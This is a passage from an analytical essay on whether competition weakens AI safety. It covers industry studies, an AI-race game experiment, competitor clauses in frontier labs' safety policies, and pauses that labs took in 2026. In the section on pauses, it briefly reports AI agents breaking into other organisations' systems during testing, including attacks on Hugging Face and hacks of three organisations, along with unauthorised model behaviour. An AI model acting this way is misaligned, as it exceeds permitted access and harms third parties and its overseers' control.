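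| Protein structures | None | Who published first, and some measures of quality | Later researchers | Faster and worse work |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Open to bargaining | Waiting times, hardly any death rates | Patients | More deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Fixed by government | Some signs of quality, with a doctor's advice | Patients | Fewer deaths |
| US airlines after 1978 | Set by airlines | Fares, and crashes after the event | Passengers and crew | No visible rise in accidents |

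A fixed price doesn't protect safety by itself, because firms then compete on whatever else their customers value. That may be good care at a hospital, but at an inspection station it is a passing result. The comparison between the two periods of hospital competition suggests that a fixed price can help, but only where customers would choose providers that offer better care.

Competition does not always protect safety, even when customers bear the harm. Patients bore it in the 1990s, and hospitals still appear to have let care get worse to improve something buyers could observe more easily. Competition seems to protect a precaution when customers want it and can tell whether they are getting it. Otherwise, the precaution needs other protection, such as the aviation authority's rules.

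This pattern is only a reasonable guess. Six settings are too few to separate the effects of price, visibility and harm, especially when researchers disagree about some of the results. The Chilean study offers a comparison within a single trade. A rival's entry made stations more lenient about both brakes and exhausts, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents. They suggest that drivers notice mechanical problems and either repair them later or drive more cautiously. Drivers have no similar personal reason to repair an exhaust that mainly affects other people.

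An AI company's customers would notice if a model kept deleting their files, and they could switch to a competitor. They have much less reason to leave because the same model would help a stranger design a weapon, and most would have no way to find out. If the pattern holds for AI, competition should improve the safety that customers experience and weaken the safety that protects everyone else. A company could then point to real progress on reliability while cutting the tests that matter most to the public.

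The studies also show only a tendency toward laxer testing under competition, which is weaker than the claim that competition forces shortcuts. In New York, 10.9% of stations without a close rival were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of stations with one. Strict testing was slightly less common under competition, but hundreds of stations with rivals still did it, so competition had not made it impossible. In Chile the effect was much larger, but stations with rivals still failed some cars.

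In Chilean car inspections, most of the leniency came with the first competitor. If AI is similar, having any rivals matters more than how many. Several companies already build frontier models, so one more entering the field would be a poor explanation for dropping a safety test, and a company would probably not restore the test if one rival left.

### How people play an invented AI race

None of these studies follows competitors from move to move, so they can't show how someone reacts to falling behind or to seeing a rival take a risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied both reactions by having people recruited online play a game. Their main analysis covers 338 players, whose average age was 28 and 44% of whom were South African.

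Each player ran an imaginary company and raced against one other player. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid slightly more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

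Only the winner risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. In one version of the game, the chance of a setback was 60% for a winner who had always chosen the unsafe option and 30% for one who had chosen it half the time. In the other versions, the maximum risk was 10% or 90%.

The table shows a player's expected points if both players picked one option and kept to it for nine rounds, the average length of a game. The last column shows the share of unsafe choices people actually made from the second round on.

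| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe players did slightly better than two safe ones, so players had little reason to be careful. At 60% and 90%, this simplified game is an assurance game, in which two players who trusted each other would both play safe. People still chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even when two consistently safe players could expect 59 points each and two consistently unsafe players only 7.

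That may have been reasonable. A player who made one unsafe move and played safe in the other eight rounds would finish half a step ahead of a rival who always played safe, with at most a 10% chance of a setback. Occasional shortcuts were therefore tempting even when playing unsafe in every round was ruinous.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice between lotteries, did not predict their choices in the race. The findings about rivals come from analyses the researchers devised later, so they need confirmation from a new experiment.

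The clearest of those findings is that players tended to copy each other. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This fits the idea that shortcuts spread because competitors react to each other. But some pairs may have contained two reckless people, which would produce a similar pattern. A different analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, found a weaker link that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

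The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, but they show this only in a chart, without stating the percentages. In their fullest analysis, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played safe, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the same estimates suggest that those in the lead took more risk. The estimate from a simpler analysis also pointed in that direction. The experiment therefore offers some support for the idea that competitors copy each other's shortcuts, but little for the idea that falling behind causes them.

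A game like this also leaves out much of what matters in AI. The players risked a few pounds of their own money, whereas an AI developer may endanger people who never agreed to the risk. The players had no customers, regulators or colleagues to object, and they couldn't negotiate with their opponent. The rules made unsafe development 50% faster, so the experiment can't show whether precautions slow real developers down.

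Every player had a rival, which is the most important limitation for the claim that competition lowers safety. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the size of the risk but kept the competition the same, so nobody knows how often these people would have chosen the unsafe option if they had been developing the technology alone. The unsafe choice paid more in each round even without the prize, so some of them would surely have taken it anyway. Adding a group of players with no opponent would show how many.

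## Competitor clauses in AI companies' safety policies

The players in that experiment tended to copy an opponent's shortcut. Some frontier developers have announced that they may do something similar. Their safety policies contain competitor clauses, which make a company's precautions depend on what its rivals do. Companies usually cite competition after they have dropped a precaution, but in a competitor clause they cite it beforehand, so outsiders can compare the prediction with what happens.

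### How an exception became the rule

The first safety policies dealt almost entirely with a company's own safeguards. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. GovAI also describes the first version as a commitment to pause.

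OpenAI's equivalent policy, the first version of its Preparedness Framework, came out in December 2023 and barred the company from deploying a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The promise included no exception for cases where competitors were less careful.

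Anthropic's 2023 policy had an emergency exception that let the company loosen its restrictions if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it, but only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic added a much wider exception in a footnote to version 2.0. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

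The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) remained much firmer than the footnote. In it, the company still called the original policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the exception the basis of the policy. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, applied to more kinds of use. Its stricter recommendation for the industry is that developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers couldn't reliably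 get around the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that paused alone might only let careless ones take the lead. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore dropped its old promise because it expected that keeping the promise would become ruinous or useless, not because doing so had already proved ruinous.

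The old policy's record up to then was fairly encouraging. The only expensive precaution it had required was the ASL-3 safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) reports that it introduced them in May 2025 "unilaterally and at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, and some companies had built similar filters against questions about biological weapons.

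### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which rivals' conduct determines what Anthropic must do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines roughly as models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
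| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

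Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless. Neither of its promises to delay applies, because it isn't ahead and not every competitor is careful. A single careless company near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic, or any other company that adopted the same wording, from both promises.

In the two-firm market where a skipped test costs each firm 30, a firm should test if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. Anthropic's second promise follows the same logic but requires much more trust. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of being careful. The chance that all four are careful is only 66%, which is not strong evidence. Anthropic would also need to know about safeguards that its rivals have good reason to keep secret. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation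 it is in and will have to use its judgement.

Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead is easier to apply, since the company can compare its models with those rivals have released. But this promise can lapse while the danger remains. If Anthropic delays a model for four months because it can't show that the model is safe, and a competitor then catches up, the company may release the model without solving the problem.

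Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, adds that the three promises do not stop the company from being cautious in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy updates that it had always been free to do so and only wanted to make this clearer, so the new sentence adds no obligation.

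Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the three situations and the admission that the feared one "has not yet arisen". But by then the company had twice rewritten the test for a highly capable model. A model now meets the test if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The test is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that looks likely to lead to further acceleration. Progress that stays steady only because AI tools offset a slowdown elsewhere does not meet this second condition.

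The definition matters about as much as Anthropic's two promises to delay, because neither promise can apply until somebody has built, or is about to build, a model that passes this test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the latest changes to the policy, none of which concerns the commitments about competitors. In October the company promised further policy proposals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that they will cover the speed of AI research as well as the safeguards on each model.

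### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME on the day it took effect. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The policy's argument depends on competitors continuing without strong safeguards while Anthropic stands still, a situation the company said had not yet arisen. The rapid progress competitors were making in February 2026 does not by itself meet that condition.

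Anthropic put less emphasis on rivals in the explanation it published the same day. Only the last of the three reasons it gave is directly about acting alone.

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported to find out more also gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic found it hard to persuade anyone else to act on such weak evidence. It also blamed American politics, which had turned towards competitiveness and growth, with little federal interest in safety rules. Finally, it thought that one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

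The ambiguous tests would be a problem even for a company with no competitors. But that company could wait for better evidence without losing its position, so competition still affects how a company responds to the ambiguity. Anthropic also says it rejected the option of defining the next levels of safeguards so leniently that it could easily comply. That would have technically kept the promise but made it meaningless, and the company deserves some credit for changing the policy openly instead.

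Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the drafting of version 3.0, defended it in a personal post. He wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that many people had understood the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

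The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was dissatisfied with the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he summarises it as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". He reports that some people now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would seriously interfere with its business. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

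Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not violate the old policy, because it changed the policy before any pause came due. It had also warned in a 2024 footnote that something like this might happen. But the critics are right that a promise is most useful when it becomes hard to keep, and that a company able to rewrite its promise at that point has given outsiders little protection.

Other people had also acted on the promise to pause. According to GovAI, policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. Someone who joined partly because of that promise has reason to complain, even if version 3.0 is the better policy.

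The timing has also raised suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two days later it announced that it had raised $30 billion from investors. The old policy was therefore about to require more of Anthropic when it had a great deal to lose. But that threshold required a written case about the risks of misaligned models, not an automatic halt, and if Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for a year, the idea predated both events. The new money also weakens any claim that Anthropic could not afford a delay, although investors may have provided it because they expected no delay.

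Anthropic had loosened its policy before without citing competition. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its main rounds of tests from three months to six, because it found that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It argued that the dangers in question came mostly from large numbers of users, so a few employees who might steal a model added little to the risk. Whether or not these were good decisions, they show that a company can loosen its safety policy for reasons unrelated to rivals.

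### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reserve the right to do

OpenAI added a competitor clause when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and determine that the change doesn't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

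OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's in one way, because OpenAI can relax its rules only after a rival releases a dangerous system. Anthropic needs no such event, since its promises to delay apply only if it is clearly ahead or if all its relevant competitors are careful. OpenAI therefore has to justify relaxing its rules, while at Anthropic anyone who wants a delay has to show that one of those conditions is met.

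On its own, the requirement to remain more protective than the rival would let OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above those of the least protective rival. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. A third company that blocks 90% and has a similar clause could then drop to 55%. Both companies would meet their requirements, but users who want dangerous help would find it much easier to get. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends largely on how OpenAI interprets "meaningfully".

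The clause may not last in this form. OpenAI is rewriting the framework as its models approach or cross the framework's original thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, links the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the framework's highest level of danger in cybersecurity. Both concerned OpenAI's own models, and the company responded by tightening its precautions, regardless of what its competitors were doing.

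In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. This promise also depended on a rival, but it treated a careful rival's lead as a reason to stop competing.

Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It added that whether Google DeepMind followed the framework itself might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not make a change conditional on announcing it or on keeping stronger safeguards than the worst developer, so a company could cite such a passage to justify almost any departure from its policy.

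Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, instead makes the definition of danger depend on what rivals have released. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic attacks it lists, if it could not reduce the risk. A model that fails this test could therefore pass it later, without any change in what it can do, because a competitor had released a model that gives the same help.

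### How small additions become a large risk

All these clauses rely to some degree on marginal risk, which is reasonable to measure but can mislead when every company uses its rivals as the baseline.

Imagine two companies, A and B, that take turns releasing a slightly more capable model. The yearly chance that somebody will use AI to cause a catastrophe starts at 1%, and each release adds 0.2 percentage points. Both companies have a rule against releasing a model that adds more than 0.25 points to the existing risk. The figures are invented.

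| Release | Company | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points |
| 2nd | B | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.2 points |
| 5th | A | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points |
| 6th | B | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.2 points |
| 10th | B | 2.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 points |

Both companies obey their rule every time, and the risk triples. If they had instead agreed to keep the total risk at or below 2%, they would have stopped after the fifth release.

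Going back is also hard for either company alone. If A withdrew all its models after the tenth release, the risk would stay at 3%, because B's newest model can do everything that A's can. A could therefore truthfully say that withdrawing them would help nobody. If B withdrew only its newest model, the risk would fall by just 0.2 points. If both companies withdrew all their models, it would fall by two points.

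The calculation also leaves out how the companies affect each other. A counts 0.2 points for each of its releases. If B releases its next model only to keep up with A, A's decision adds 0.4 points, more than its own rule allows. Arbel and Tokson's example of o1 and DeepSeek raises the same problem. A company can treat its rivals' actions as a fixed baseline only if they would have acted the same way without that company.

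Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME he was worried about Anthropic's new policy. He thought that without fixed thresholds that force a company to stop, the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably reply that once a rival has released a model that will help anyone build a certain weapon, another company that refuses the same help protects almost nobody. Refusing may even increase the danger if the company's customers move to the less careful rival. An absolute limit would also have odd results. In the example, once A and B had pushed the total risk above 2%, a third company would have to stay out of the market even if its model added no risk. Defenders can argue that a company should be judged on what it can change, and that the total is a matter for governments.

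In version 3.4 of its safety policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Normally, the chief executive and one other official can approve it.

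These rules would make the argument harder to use quietly, but they don't make it a sound argument. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't avoid those risks by acting alone, but the developers together could, as could a government that regulates all of them. The definition therefore assumes part of the competition claim that the analysis is supposed to test.

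### An outside count of weakened promises

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence from published documents and a company questionnaire. A panel of outside experts grades each company in areas such as risk assessment, safety policies and governance, and the institute averages the grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and no other company got higher than a D. In the Summer 2026 edition, the institute found that four companies had weakened earlier commitments to stop.

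This finding shows that Anthropic's change was part of a wider trend. Companies may have been copying each other's shortcuts, but a count of weakened promises can't distinguish that from several other explanations. The companies' models were all approaching the thresholds at about the same time, which made their promises harder to keep. The American government had also lost interest in safety rules, so breaking a promise was less likely to bring a penalty.

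The institute isn't neutral about promises to stop. In March 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 it campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence. It chooses the questions and the experts, although the experts set the grades. A reader who thinks a unilateral pause would do harm could accept that four companies weakened their promises and still consider the new policies better. The finding that the companies weakened their promises is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies.

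### What Anthropic showed, predicted and assumed

Of the four conditions that a justification has to meet, Anthropic's case for version 3.0 is better supported on some than on others.

Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard alone at a reasonable cost, which weakens its case, but it predicts that the next levels will be different. As an example, it cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states' highest-priority operations "currently not possible". This is RAND's fifth and strictest level, while the industry recommendations in version 3.0 mostly ask for something close to the fourth. The obstacle is also more technical than competitive, because nobody can meet the fifth level yet. Competition matters here only if a company without rivals would wait until it could meet that level.

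Anthropic predicts that a company that paused alone would lose influence over the technology, which is plausible for a long pause. But it doesn't say how long a pause it has in mind, how large its lead is or how much ground it would lose each month. Amodei later wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, it had taken such losses and stayed at the frontier. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic also chose in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither example shows what a year-long pause would do, but together they suggest that Anthropic could have kept its old promise if the delays were short.

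Anthropic mostly assumes that the world would be less safe without it at the frontier. This would be true only if the remaining developers were more careless, but by Anthropic's own account the biggest of them had adopted similar policies and some had copied its safeguards. Those developers would also have to do more harm than Anthropic might do by continuing with inadequate safeguards. Anthropic does not compare the two harms in the policy. It writes only that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe".

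Anthropic showed part of what the condition on joint arrangements requires. Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier models by February 2026, and the company had supported rules such as California's SB 53. But it had not shown that the other leading developers would refuse a mutual promise to pause. The second promise in its appendix offers such an arrangement, but sets such a high standard of evidence that no rival could easily accept it.

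## What happened when AI companies slowed down anyway

Anthropic defended its new policy by predicting that a company that paused alone would lose influence over the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI have each slowed down several times while their rivals carried on. If competition makes restraint impossible, each slowdown should have either ended quickly under pressure or seriously harmed the company.

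| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Release of the first Claude model | Until March 2023 | Safety research on the model |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos | Until June | Access for selected organisations from April, and sales of other models |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Sales, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards |
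| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Other training, and sales |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | About two months at most | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Astra 6.2 was out by late November | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller experiments, and sales |

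Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

### Finished models that Anthropic kept back

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), an essay on its strategy, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because the company didn't want to speed up AI progress. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

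OpenAI released its chatbot first. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. Google, like Anthropic, had kept its chatbot technology from general use, but it announced a public product in February 2023. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude delayed the race by a few months at most, and the company lost its chance to have the first hugely popular chatbot. This case supports the view that cautious companies lose ground to competitors, although nobody knows whether Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT did.

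The loss did not ruin Anthropic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 the company completed the largest initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) on record. But a company that waited and then went bankrupt would get much less attention today, so looking only at the survivors probably makes waiting seem safer than it is.

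The second model was Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations a preview version so they could repair their systems first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

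That is Amodei's own estimate, and he has an interest in making the sacrifice look large. A restricted release can also suit a company that is short of computing power, or make customers more eager. Still, Anthropic withheld its best model from most of the people who would have paid for it for about four months, while its rivals kept selling theirs.

### Pauses that followed accidents

The delays of August and September came after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at preparing models for release, and put its largest planned run on hold, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 31 August Anthropic announced its own pause in higher-risk environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier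 that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Staff found the hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

OpenAI stopped again in September. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, and later called this a "real competitive cost". On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

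Anthropic did not wait for OpenAI, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by Thanksgiving, according to Mowshowitz, so any ground it lost in September did not keep it out of the market for long.

These pauses show that companies can stop work while rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that companies will sacrifice their own interests for safety, because an accident changes what is in a company's interest. Managers who have just seen a break-in expect more damage from a skipped test, so they may keep the test even if they care just as much about winning.

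OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that gives an AI agent access to its computer systems will notice if the agent ignores instructions, and may switch to a competitor. The evidence from other industries suggests that competition tends to protect the kind of safety that customers can see.

### Six weeks without an accident

Anthropic's latest delay is more informative because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, he announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The reason he gave, according to WPXI, was wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". If the work on security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) is not good enough by January, he will extend the delay.

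UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has meanwhile moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. It has also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Amodei concedes in the essay's notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time, though not nearly all of it.

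Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models until the company has better filters against misuse. Holding back finished models could reduce sales immediately, whereas a training delay affects them only months later.

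When Anthropic trains a model that goes beyond the current frontier, it also waits 14 days before letting its researchers use that model to improve the abilities of later ones. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor, and wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

The 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic's research little at present, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the improvement. If the new model would make them 10% faster, two weeks without it would set them back about a day and a half. If it would make them 50% faster, they would lose a week, or more than six weeks under a 90-day rule. The rule therefore slows research more as AI gets better at AI research, which is also when the rule would matter most.

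Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival were three months, the delay could use up nearly half of it. But METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, a company moving twice as fast in the other 46 would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as it had the year before.

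On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under its proposal, developers could pass each capability threshold only if they demonstrated adequate safeguards. OpenAI also argued that without common rules a careful company would lose out to competitors that ignore the risks, and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards. Yet OpenAI had made at least one such decision in September, when it paused alone.

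### Signs of a commercial cost

Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious sign of harm from holding back Mythos. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Such half-year accounts are normally unaudited. For the third quarter, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites $16.8 billion, a figure that came from Bloomberg and was not in the prospectus. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts growth at 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. Together, these figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

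Revenue more than doubled in the quarter when most customers couldn't use Mythos, and growth slowed after the restriction ended. The restriction may still have cost Anthropic revenue, which might have tripled without it. Mowshowitz mostly blames the slower third quarter on the models Anthropic did sell. Many people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, disappointing products hurt Anthropic more than caution did, but holding back its strongest model may have been one reason its products disappointed.

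The prospectus also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but the loss has little to do with restraint. Mowshowitz attributes about $72 billion of it to an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed money that lenders could convert into shares, and the amount it owed them rose with the company's value. Over the same six months, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

The financial effects of the November delay will take longer to appear. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so the company needs a steady supply of new ones. But starting to train a model six weeks late doesn't reduce sales until the date the model would otherwise have been released.

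At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the new model's delay led customers to spend 10% less over that period, Anthropic would lose roughly $0.8 billion. It also has to pay for computers that it may not fully use. Under one contract, with SpaceXAI, it expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, or $4.3 billion for six weeks. Much of that capacity could serve customers or smaller experiments during the delay, so only part of the money would be wasted. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public, and the IPO raised another $81 billion.

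The calculation leaves out the worst possibility, that customers leave during the delay and never return. But Yeni Şafak notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed in the lead for long, which suggests that companies that fall behind can catch up. Competition for the lead is still real, and Mowshowitz's Thanksgiving update includes praise for Google's new Gemini Neon from users who found it better than Fable 5.2 at hard problems.

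Investors didn't seem alarmed either. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their first-day price the previous Wednesday, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9%. The rise isn't good evidence that investors approved of the caution, because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it, according to Tech Trenches.

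Investors may also have already known about the delay. Tech Trenches quotes Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, as disclosing that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. If this is the same delay, as the blog assumes, investors had known about it for five weeks, and the jump in the share price is very weak evidence of how they judged it. The $81 billion they paid in the IPO is better evidence, because they paid it after reading about the delay and a warning that Anthropic's precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't take similar ones.

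### What Amodei and Calvin each counted

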